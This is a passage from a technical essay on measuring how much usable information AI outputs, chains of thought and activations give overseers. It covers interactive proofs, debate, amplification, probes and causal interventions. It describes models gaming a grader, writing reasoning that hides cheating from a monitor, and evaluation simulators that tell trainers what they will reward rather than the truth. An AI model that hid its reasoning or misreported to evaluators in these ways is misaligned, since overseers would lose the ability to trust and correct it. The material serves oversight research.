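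A model can also try to exploit the estimate. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, on science questions and told it that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of chains of thought containing the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%. But another model flagged explicit attempts to exploit the grader in only about 1% of cases, and the estimated mutual information rose only modestly.

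They suggest calculating the reward with another model's probabilities, such as the monitor's. A code that the monitor could not read would then earn little reward. This would bring the reward closer to usable information for the monitor, but the reward would still measure how well the monitor can predict the whole output, including details unrelated to the property. The reward for correct verdicts targets the property directly but needs labels.

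### When a monitor misses what the model uses

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that failed even though the model represented relevant information and apparently used it. They asked DeepSeek-14B, a reasoning model, to look for security vulnerabilities in 200 pieces of code. Linear probes on its activations could detect whether its reasoning contained particular steps, such as identifying a vulnerability. Given one text with such a step and one without, the probes ranked them correctly 84% to 98% of the time.

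The model had its own reasoning as input when the researchers recorded these activations, and classifiers that saw only the text did about as well as the probes. The researchers therefore tested whether the model used the information by removing the part of the activations that one of the probes relied on. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random parts changed it in 5 to 11. The difference is borderline evidence that the model used the information (p = 0.051).

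Three OpenAI models then served as a jury. They saw the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer, and labelled each analysis correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury matched the human label in 42% of the 59 cases, whereas always choosing "correct" would have matched it in 53%. In one case, the model claimed that null characters inside text would make a program reserve too little memory. All three jurors accepted this claim, but the error cannot occur because the relevant functions all stop at the first null character.

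A second human expert with the same material agreed with the human labels much more often than the jury did. On a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the expert scored 0.56 and the jury about 0.15. The material was therefore more usable for this expert than for the jury, although the jury's slight agreement suggests that its labels also carried some information.

The experiment does not prove that the model represented the information the jury missed, because the probes detected whether the reasoning contained a certain step, while the jury had to judge whether the analysis was right. A model can represent the claim that a program is vulnerable without representing that the claim is false.

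In the other case, a monitor's success did not show that the model's reasoning had helped it. The monitor had to detect whether a false claim of expert endorsement had changed the model's answer, and it was right in all 22 test cases. But the monitor knew the correct answer, and a rule that used only the model's final answer was also right every time. The reasoning therefore could not add any usable information beyond the final answer in this test.

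### Predicting and checking

A reader who cannot factorise 8,633 can still check that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Suppose two readers must predict the smaller of the number's two prime factors. Both have ruled out every prime below 20, which leaves 16 candidates, and neither has time to search further. Without help, each gives every candidate a probability of 1/16, for a loss of 4 bits.

A helper now writes "89 × 97" beside the number. One reader, the checker, multiplies 89 by 97 before relying on the note. The other, the believer, accepts the note without checking it. If all helpers are honest, both readers give 89 a probability of 100% and have a loss of zero. The note carries 4 bits of usable information for each reader.

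If a dishonest helper writes "83 × 97" instead, the checker multiplies the numbers, gets 8,051, ignores the note and again has a loss of 4 bits. The believer gives 83 a probability of 100%, so its loss is infinite. A more cautious believer who gave 83 a probability of 99% would still have a loss of 10.6 bits.

Usable information is the same for these readers when all helpers are honest, because the multiplication never changes a forecast. If V contains both ways of reading the note, the lowest loss is zero whichever one the overseer uses.

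A test with some dishonest helpers would show a difference between the believer and the checker. If one note in ten names a wrong candidate at random, a believer who knows this has an average loss of 0.86 bits at best, while the checker's is 0.39. The believer's figure also depends on helpers continuing to lie at the same rate.

The checker has a different protection, since no note can leave them worse off than having no note. Optional ignorance does not provide this. It ensures that the believer's family contains a way to ignore the note, but the believer cannot tell when to use it.

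### Interactive proofs

Computer scientists design interactive proofs to provide this protection. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. The proof must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. It must also be sound, meaning that for every false claim

max over provers of P(the verifier accepts the claim) ≤ s

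where s is a small number. Usable information instead averages over whatever sources the overseer happens to receive. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes a similar distinction between soundness, which has to hold against every prover, and a model's ability to convince the verifier, which researchers measure over a distribution of inputs.

Interaction can let verifiers check facts that they cannot perceive. Suppose a colour-blind verifier holds two balls that look identical to them, and a prover claims that the colours differ. A written statement would not protect the verifier from a false claim, but a repeated test can. The verifier hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the prover whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the prover can always tell. If the colours are the same, the prover has to guess,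 and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

Soundness makes the verifier unlikely to accept a false claim, but it does not guarantee any minimum amount of usable information when the prover is hostile. The prover can still refuse to answer, even when the claim is true, and the verifier then learns nothing.

The theory also assumes that the verifier carries out every check correctly. But people make mistakes, and a prover who knew which mistakes a reviewer tends to make could choose false claims that exploit them.

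### Debate and its alternatives

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* why the classical results do not carry over directly to AI oversight. In theory, a single prover can convince a verifier of the answer to any problem that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the input's length. But this requires a complete mathematical description of the computation, and oversight tasks often depend on an oracle, a source of answers whose workings nobody can specify, such as human judgement or the web.

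Debate was a response to this problem. Irving and colleagues proved that two competing provers can cover the same class of problems, and their proof still works when the computation uses an oracle. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* analyses a version called debate with cross-examination. One prover goes through a long computation, stating the probability of each next bit. The other can accept each statement or stop and dispute it, in which case the verifier consults the oracle about that one statement and decides who is right. The verifier can therefore judge a computation that they could not feasibly carry out.

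In the factoring example, suppose the reader can only multiply single digits. An opponent could point out that 83 × 97 must end in 1, because 3 × 7 = 21, whereas 8,633 ends in 3. The reader can check this and reject the false note. But if both debaters benefit from the same lie, neither mentions the last digit, and the reader can only believe or ignore them. This is part of why Chen and colleagues object to debate, which assumes that the debaters have equal ability and that one of them is truthful.

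They propose proofs with a single prover for robust computations, whose result stays the same even if a small share of the oracle's answers change. Suppose the oracle's answers are 10,000 human judgements, which the prover reports, and the verdict would stay the same if up to 5% of them changed. To reverse the verdict, the prover has to falsify more than 500. If the verifier asks people about 60 of these judgements chosen at random, it has more than a 95% chance of exposing at least one false report. With the same 5% tolerance, 60 checks would also be enough for a million judgements.

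The verifier must also ensure that the prover asked the right questions, combined the answers correctly and did not change its reports after learning which ones the verifier would check. In the protocol for questions that depend on earlier answers, the prover first sends checksums, short summaries that limit how it can change the reports later. Some protocols are sound against provers with unlimited computing power, while others assume that the prover's computing power is realistically limited.

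Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no such system can work for every computation with an oracle. Their example of a legal contract shows why. If a contract is acceptable only when every passage is correct, a single bad passage among 10,000 changes the verdict, and 60 random checks would find it less than 1% of the time. They suggest making tasks more robust by asking several people each question. That would protect against occasional human error, but the answers about one passage would still be only one ten-thousandth of the total.

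Another approach uses the fact that developers can save a model's state and return to it. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), the verifier can rewind the prover to an earlier point and ask a different question. The restored state contains no record of the first question or its answer, so the prover cannot adjust its new answer to fit the earlier one. The paper's construction is more efficient than earlier ones that work with an oracle and do not assume a truthful prover, but it requires the verifier to control the machine that runs the prover.

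### Amplification and universality

Debate and interactive proofs mainly change the source, whereas amplification can be seen as enlarging the predictive family. Let V₀ contain everything a person can do alone, V₁ everything the same person can do with assistants who have the abilities in V₀, V₂ everything they can do with assistants who have the abilities in V₁, and so on. The person can always ignore the assistants, so each family contains the one before it, and V-entropy never rises from one family to the next.

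However, usable information may not increase steadily as layers of assistants are added. Suppose the target is whether a row of 1,024 random bits contains an odd number of ones, and a person has time to combine only two bits or two assistants' answers. With one layer of assistants, the team can cover four bits, and each further layer doubles this number. With eight layers, the team covers 512 bits and still can't do better than guess whether the total is odd, so the row carries 0 bits of usable information. With nine layers, the team covers the whole row, which then carries 1 bit.

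Errors also accumulate, as they do in a chain of inferences. If each of the nine-layer team's 1,023 comparisons has an independent 0.1% chance of error, the final answer is right only 56% of the time. If the assistants are dishonest, the person at the top is in the believer's position unless he or she can check their answers.

A fact may also remain out of reach no matter how many layers the overseer adds. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano proposes a condition that would rule this out for any information a model has. He calls a question-answering system ascription universal if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. He argues that the alignment of amplification largely depends on whether an idealised version meets this condition. In that version, a person consults copies of themselves, who can consult further copies without limit.

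To see what "better informed" means, imagine an observer who has heard the overseer's answers and then learns what the model believes. If the overseer is better informed, the model's beliefs give the observer no reason to change their mind. A rough equivalent in terms of usable information is

I_W(K → Y | R) = 0 for every question Y

where K is what the model believes, R is what the overseer reports, and W is the observer's predictive family.

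The equivalence is only rough because usable information depends on how well forecasts match the truth, while Christiano's condition depends on what the observer has reason to believe. Suppose a model assumes, for no good reason, that thieves strike only on Tuesdays, and happens to be right. It would predict thefts better than a well-informed overseer, so its beliefs would carry usable information that the overseer's reports lack. But the observer would have no reason to trust the model's assumption, so the overseer could still meet Christiano's condition.

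The condition also covers questions whose answers nobody can check, so a developer could not show that it holds by measuring usable information on a set of test questions. In the diamond example, the overseer would have to know about the tampering whenever the prediction model has detected it, even if nobody ever discovers the theft. Christiano later expected that amplification will always miss some knowledge, which implies that it would eventually fail to meet the condition.

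## What an average over one fixed distribution leaves out

Usable information is an average over one joint distribution, which specifies how often each combination of source and target occurs, so rare combinations barely affect it. It also doesn't depend on why the source predicts the target, and it may stop being accurate when a model adapts to its monitor or encounters conditions that weren't in training.

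### Rare events

Suppose one program in 10,000 contains a backdoor. An overseer who forecasts a 0.01% chance for every program has an expected loss of only 0.0015 bits, so a source that exposes every backdoor carries 0.0015 bits of usable information. A clue that predicts a fair coin flip correctly 60% of the time carries 0.029 bits, about 20 times as much.

Dividing by each target's V-entropy corrects this comparison, giving 100% for the backdoors and 3% for the coin. But this doesn't help when the rare event is one possible value of a broader target. Suppose the overseer classifies each program as sound, buggy or backdoored, where 10% are buggy and 0.01% are backdoored. A source that exposes every bug but no backdoors removes 99.7% of the uncertainty, while one that exposes every backdoor but no bugs removes 0.3%.

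Rare events are also hard to measure. A test set of 10,000 programs has a 37% chance of containing no backdoors, and a source that exposes them would then appear almost worthless. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value would take about 800,000 programs. The worst-case guarantee that Xu and colleagues prove requires far more programs. If predictors can forecast probabilities as low as 0.01%, bringing the guarantee's term for unrepresentative samples below 0.0015 bits takes about 2 billion.

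A developer could test on a set in which half of the programs have backdoors, but changing the distribution changes the result. Suppose a monitor flags every backdoored program and 1% of sound ones. On the balanced set, the flags remove 96% of the uncertainty about which programs have backdoors. On the original programs, the flags remove 45%, and about 99 out of 100 flags are false alarms.

### Scores and weights for rare events

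Pointwise usable information measures how much a source improves the forecast for a single example, so it makes rare events visible. A source that exposes every backdoor scores 13.3 bits on a backdoored program and 0.00014 bits on a sound one. However, the tester can calculate these scores only by knowing which programs have backdoors.

A source can also score highly by revealing a fact that doesn't matter. If one program in 10,000 contains a comment in Welsh, a source that reveals this also scores 13.3 bits. The overseer may also fail to recognise the danger despite a high score. Raising the forecast for a backdoored program from 0.01% to 1% scores 6.6 bits, but the overseer would still consider the program almost certainly sound.

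Another repair is to multiply the log loss on backdoored programs by a weight, w. If a fraction p of programs have backdoors, the forecast with the lowest weighted loss is no longer p but

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With p = 0.0001 and w = 9,999, q is 50%, and a source that exposes every backdoor reduces the weighted loss by 2 bits. Apart from a constant factor, this weighting gives the same results as a test set with equal numbers of backdoored and sound programs. The drawback is that the overseer's best forecast no longer matches the true probability of a backdoor. The forecast is 50%, but only one program in 10,000 has a backdoor.

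Utility-based usable information avoids this distortion by scoring decisions instead of forecasts, but it requires a careful choice of utility. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* mentions recall, the share of real cases that an observer catches, as a measure that matters for oversight. But an overseer can achieve perfect recall by flagging every program without looking at any of them, so if utility were recall alone, no source would carry any usable information. The utility must therefore also penalise false alarms.

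Take the reviewer who gains 1 point for approving a sound program and 0 for rejecting any program, and suppose that approving one with a backdoor loses K points. The table gives the value per program of a source that exposes every backdoor:

| Loss from approving a backdoor (K) | Best policy without the source | Value of the source |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Approve everything | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | Approve everything | 0.10 |
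| 10,000 | Reject everything | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | Reject everything | 1.00 |

The clue about the coin is worth 0.10 points if each correct guess earns 1 point, so the source that exposes backdoors is more valuable than the clue when K exceeds 1,000.

Its value stops rising when K reaches about 10,000, because beyond that point a reviewer without the source would reject every program and avoid the loss. The utility therefore has to reflect the reviewer's real options. If the reviewer's employer barred them from rejecting every program, the value would keep rising with K. Someone must also choose the events and their weights in advance, so a danger nobody thought of gets no extra weight.

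### Correlation and knowledge

A source can carry usable information about a fact that the model does not represent. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models* (2024) gives an example. A classifier may have no feature for an applicant's sex, but if it has one for occupation, anyone who learns that the applicant is a nurse can infer that the applicant is probably a woman. If 10% of applicants are nurses, 90% of nurses are women and half of all applicants are women, knowing whether an applicant is a nurse provides about 0.06 bits of information on the applicant's sex.

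The same can happen with a chain of thought. Suppose half of the programming problems a model is given are hard, and it writes longer reasoning for those. Its programs have a flaw 40% of the time on hard problems and 10% of the time on easy ones, and the model never notices the flaws. The length of the reasoning then carries 0.09 bits about whether a program is flawed. An overseer could use this evidence to find flawed programs, but would be wrong to conclude that the model knows about the flaws.

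Usable information depends only on the predictive family V and the joint distribution of source and target, so no choice of V can show whether a model uses the information in its activations. Two models could have the same activations on every program in the distribution, including one activation that indicates whether the program is flawed. The first model might use that activation to decide whether to warn the user, while the second never uses it. The activations would still carry the same usable information about flaws in both models.

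### Control tasks

A related problem is that a probe trained on a network's activations may learn a task by itself rather than find the answer in the activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if a representation preserves all of the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang introduced the control task that Voita and Titov later used, in which a probe has to memorise a random tag for each word.

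Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table shows results for predicting parts of speech from the first layer of ELMo, with accuracy in percent and selectivity in percentage points:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, trained with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
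| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the probes with 1,000 hidden units could also memorise most of the random tags. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units made the probe more selective, but dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, did not.

Selectivity can also change which representation looks better. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was 96.6% accurate, slightly less than one on the first layer, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe on the first layer may be more accurate because that layer makes each word easier to identify.

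*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, interprets high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. Results in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) complicate this. A prompt-based probing method predicted random tags with 74% accuracy, which would make it look unselective. But all three methods in the study did much worse on the random tags when the researchers replaced the trained language model with a random one. The score on a control task therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe.

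Control tasks also do not rule out a misleading correlation. In the programming example, the length of the reasoning predicts flaws but could not predict labels assigned to programs at random. A probe that uses only length would therefore have positive selectivity, even though the model never detects a flaw.

*Excess Separability* (2026) adds a control for this kind of problem in probes that test whether a model saw a set of benchmark questions during training. Those questions may differ from the comparison set in other ways, such as style, and a probe could detect those differences instead. The method therefore requires a control task with random labels and a comparison with the strongest classifier that developers can build from the surface differences.

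Conditional usable information applies the same idea to the programming example. If the overseer already knows the length of the reasoning, information that the source provides only through length drops to zero. Conditioning handles correlations that someone has identified, but others may remain. A low score is also hard to interpret. *Excess Separability* notes that a failed linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen place in the network.

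### Causal interventions

Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by altering the activations that seem to carry it, as in the experiment on DeepSeek-14B's search for security vulnerabilities. If the model's behaviour does not change, the probe may have found only a correlation.

An intervention can distinguish the two models with identical activations, because it creates cases outside the original distribution. Changing the activation for flaws would alter the warnings of the model that uses that activation, but would not alter the other model's behaviour.

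The results can be ambiguous, as they were for DeepSeek-14B, because removing any part of the activations may disrupt unrelated processing. A network may also store the same fact in several places, so removing one copy may have no effect. A model can also represent a fact without using it for the task researchers test.

### When the source adapts to the overseer

The definition assumes a fixed source, but training can change the source in response to whoever is reading it. For example, the usual method for hiding a sensitive attribute, such as gender, trains an encoder to produce features from which an attacker cannot predict the attribute.

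Xu and colleagues point out that this method minimises usable information for the attacker's predictive family. Let Z be the features, U the attribute and φ the encoder's parameters. If V can match the overall frequency of each value of U, then H_V(U) does not depend on the encoder. Minimising I_V(Z → U) therefore means solving

min over φ of sup over f in V of E[log f[Z](U)]

so that even the best predictor in V has a high loss. This objective does not limit what predictors outside V can extract.

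They tested how much this matters on three datasets: Adult, where the attribute was gender; German Credit, where it was age; and Heritage Health, where it was one of 18 combinations of age and gender. They used three predictive families:

- **A** predicts the attribute from the training examples, weighting each by its distance from the new case.
- **B** is a neural network with two layers.
- **C** is a neural network with three layers and a slightly different activation function.

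Features trained against one of the three families usually were not fully protected against attacks by the other two. In one case, features trained against family A looked evenly mixed when plotted, as intended, but family B could still predict the attribute with an AUC of 0.857. For an attribute with two values, this means family B would rank a random pair of people from different groups correctly about 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

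Even a new attacker of the same kind can do better than the one used in training. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), the accuracy of the attacker used in training fell to 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, but a new attacker with the same architecture and training data reached 56.0%. The first attacker had evidently not found the best predictor in its family.

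*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that separate logistic regressions still recovered considerable information about attributes that training was meant to hide. According to the paper, this is especially likely when the attacker used in training is too limited or when the attribute is correlated with what the model has to predict.

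For an overseer, a monitor whose verdicts affect training is the equivalent of the attacker. Rewarding a model whenever the monitor finds nothing wrong pushes the model to write reasoning in which that monitor cannot detect cheating. The model could stop cheating, but it could also keep cheating and change how it writes, as the models rewarded for passing a monitor did. In that case, the usable information the monitor had before training cannot be used to predict what it has afterwards.

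If V is that one monitor, a low value of I_V(X → Y) after training does not show that the source lacks information about cheating. The developer should test the reasoning with monitors that had no influence on training, especially ones that work differently. These monitors can find information that the original monitor misses, but they cannot rule out that another reader would find more.

Suppose a model can write its plans in English, French or a private code, and training rewards it for hiding them from the monitor. If the monitor reads only English, the model may switch to French. If the developer then trains the model against a monitor that reads both languages, the model may switch to the private code. Enlarging the predictive family never raises V-entropy when the distribution stays fixed, but if the model makes both switches, the stronger monitor learns no more than the weaker one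 did, and French speakers can no longer read the plans.

A source may also become less informative from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and calls for auditing techniques that go beyond examining the chain of thought.

### Giving the answer that the trainer will reward

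Christiano describes a model that could give accurate reports throughout training and misleading ones later. In the example of Alice, M is a model that predicts what she will say, and M* is a model with the same knowledge plus the "last mile" of machinery needed to describe her thoughts.

To obtain M*, the trainer designs a loss function, L(x, y), that scores each answer y to a question x. It penalises false answers to questions the trainer can check, and implausible or inconsistent answers to questions the trainer can't check. This would rule out M, which has no mechanism for inventing a believable story about Alice's thoughts.

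But a third model could do well by giving, for each question x, the answer y that minimises L(x, y). Christiano calls this the instrumental policy. When asked what Alice is thinking, the model predicts which answer the trainer will reward. The trainer can observe their own response, so M's existing ability to predict checkable facts would be enough to make this prediction. The policy may also be simpler than the machinery for describing Alice's thoughts.

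A weak model might follow the instrumental policy badly because it wouldn't understand the trainer well enough. A capable model could use the policy to achieve a loss at least as low as that of M*, since it could give the honest answer whenever that answer had the lowest loss. If the truth sometimes looked slightly wrong to the trainer, the instrumental policy would achieve a lower loss than honesty.

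Honesty may have one advantage over the instrumental policy, which is that it takes less computation, because a model that follows the instrumental policy may have to work out what is true before deciding what to say. A trainer could try to favour models that use less computation. Christiano sees some potential in this, but he doesn't think developers could simply substitute this preference for a preference for simple models without making their systems less competitive.

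### An impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues prove a formal version of this concern. They describe the environment as a causal influence diagram, a network of variables with arrows showing which ones affect which. An agent observes some of the variables and answers a question about another, Y. An evaluator makes its best guess about Y from what it can observe. The agent earns 1 point if its answer matches the evaluator's guess and 0 otherwise. An agent that always gives the evaluator's guess is called an evaluation simulator. The human simulator in the diamond example is a special case.

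One theorem applies when the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training. This means that in some situations the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth, given what the agent observes:

argmax over y of P(E = y | observations) ≠ argmax over y of P(Y = y | observations)

Suppose an engineer labels programs as correct or incorrect, and the agent, which can always tell which programs are correct, earns points for matching the labels. If the engineer mislabels a random 10% of programs, the true label is still the most likely one, so honesty earns the most points on average. But if the engineer mislabels 60% of the programs written in an unusual style, the agent can recognise the style and earn more points by giving the wrong answer. Every agent with the highest possible average score in training then simulates the evaluator, giving whichever label the engineer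 is most likely to give.

The impossibility theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other conditions. In training, giving the answer most likely to be true and matching the evaluator are exactly the same behaviour. An agent that aims to match the evaluator in all conditions therefore gets the highest possible score in training, but gives false answers wherever the evaluator would be wrong. A training method that selects agents only by their training score may produce this agent instead of an honest one.

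The theorem does not give the probability of this outcome. The developers might get an honest agent, but they can't be certain of it.

Both theorems depend on simplifying assumptions. The agent and its developers use the same variables, so translating between their concepts poses no difficulty. The agent is never mistaken about what it observes, and each question asks for the value of a single variable. The evaluator has a correct model of the world, an assumption Friedl and colleagues call overly optimistic.

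The theorem about learnable mistakes also assumes that the agent's answer does not affect anything else that influences its reward, and that the best policy depends on how likely different events are. It holds for almost all such environments. Real models do not always earn the maximum reward, so the theorem describes an ideal agent.

Using log loss as the reward would not solve the problem. A forecaster minimises expected log loss by stating its actual probability estimates, but only if the trainer scores the forecast against what happened. If the trainer uses the evaluator's verdict instead, the forecaster does best by predicting the verdict.

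### Equal usable information in training

Suppose an honest reporter has correct beliefs and the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. Let R_h be the honest reporter's answer and R_s the evaluation simulator's answer. These are equal in every training case, so each has the same joint distribution with the truth, Y. It follows that

I_V(R_h → Y) = I_V(R_s → Y)

on the training distribution for every predictive family V. Replacing log loss with another utility, scoring individual examples or taking the overseer's background knowledge into account would not help, because the two reporters give identical answers.

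In the diamond example, suppose the diamond is gone half the time and every training case is simple. After training, one case in 1,000 is hard, and in those cases the simulator always reports that the diamond is safe. The table shows usable information about whether the diamond is gone, in bits:

| Reporter | Training cases | All cases after training | Hard cases after training |
|---|---|---|---|
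| Honest reporter | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Evaluation simulator | 1 | 0.994 | 0 |

Even a test on the new distribution would show a difference of only 0.006 bits, although the simulator misses every hidden theft. The pointwise score would reveal the failure, since the simulator scores about −9 bits on each one. But the tester could calculate that score only if they knew the diamond was gone.

### Evidence from inside the model

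The two reporters may work differently inside even when they give the same answers. Christiano and colleagues consider a test case in which the prediction model is a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. Some of these variables could represent what is at each location in the building. The direct translator would use them, while the human simulator would use only the footage and the planned actions.

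An intervention could then tell the direct translator from the human simulator, even in a simple case. If researchers changed the variables that represent the diamond's location but kept the footage and planned actions the same, the direct translator would change its answer and the human simulator would not. The usable information in the answers alone cannot provide this evidence, because it depends only on how often answers and facts occur together.

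However, access to the model's internals is not enough, since both reporters already have it. The researchers would also need to know which variables represent the diamond. A real network's variables are not labeled, and Christiano and colleagues expect its reasoning to be much messier than a Bayes net. Finding the right variables may therefore require the translation into human terms that the overseer lacks.

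A probe trained on simple cases may not find them either. In those cases, the diamond is in the vault exactly when a person would believe it is, so a probe could learn to detect either the diamond's location or the person's belief with the same loss. Control tasks would not distinguish the two probes, because neither relies on memorising random labels. As with calibrating V, researchers would need cases in which the person is wrong and someone else knows the truth.

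A simulator might also represent the truth before computing what to report. Finding the truth in its activations with a probe would then not show that its answers are honest. The probe could still help the overseer, who could rely on it instead of the reporter if it kept working in hard cases.

The impossibility theorem does not rule out this approach, because it covers training methods that depend only on an agent's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, to provide feedback during training, but they leave this for future work. Such feedback would create the same risk as training against a monitor, since the model might learn to satisfy the probe without becoming honest. Developers could instead use the probe only for testing. But if they keep discarding models that fail and training new ones until one passes, they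 may still select a model that the probe cannot read.
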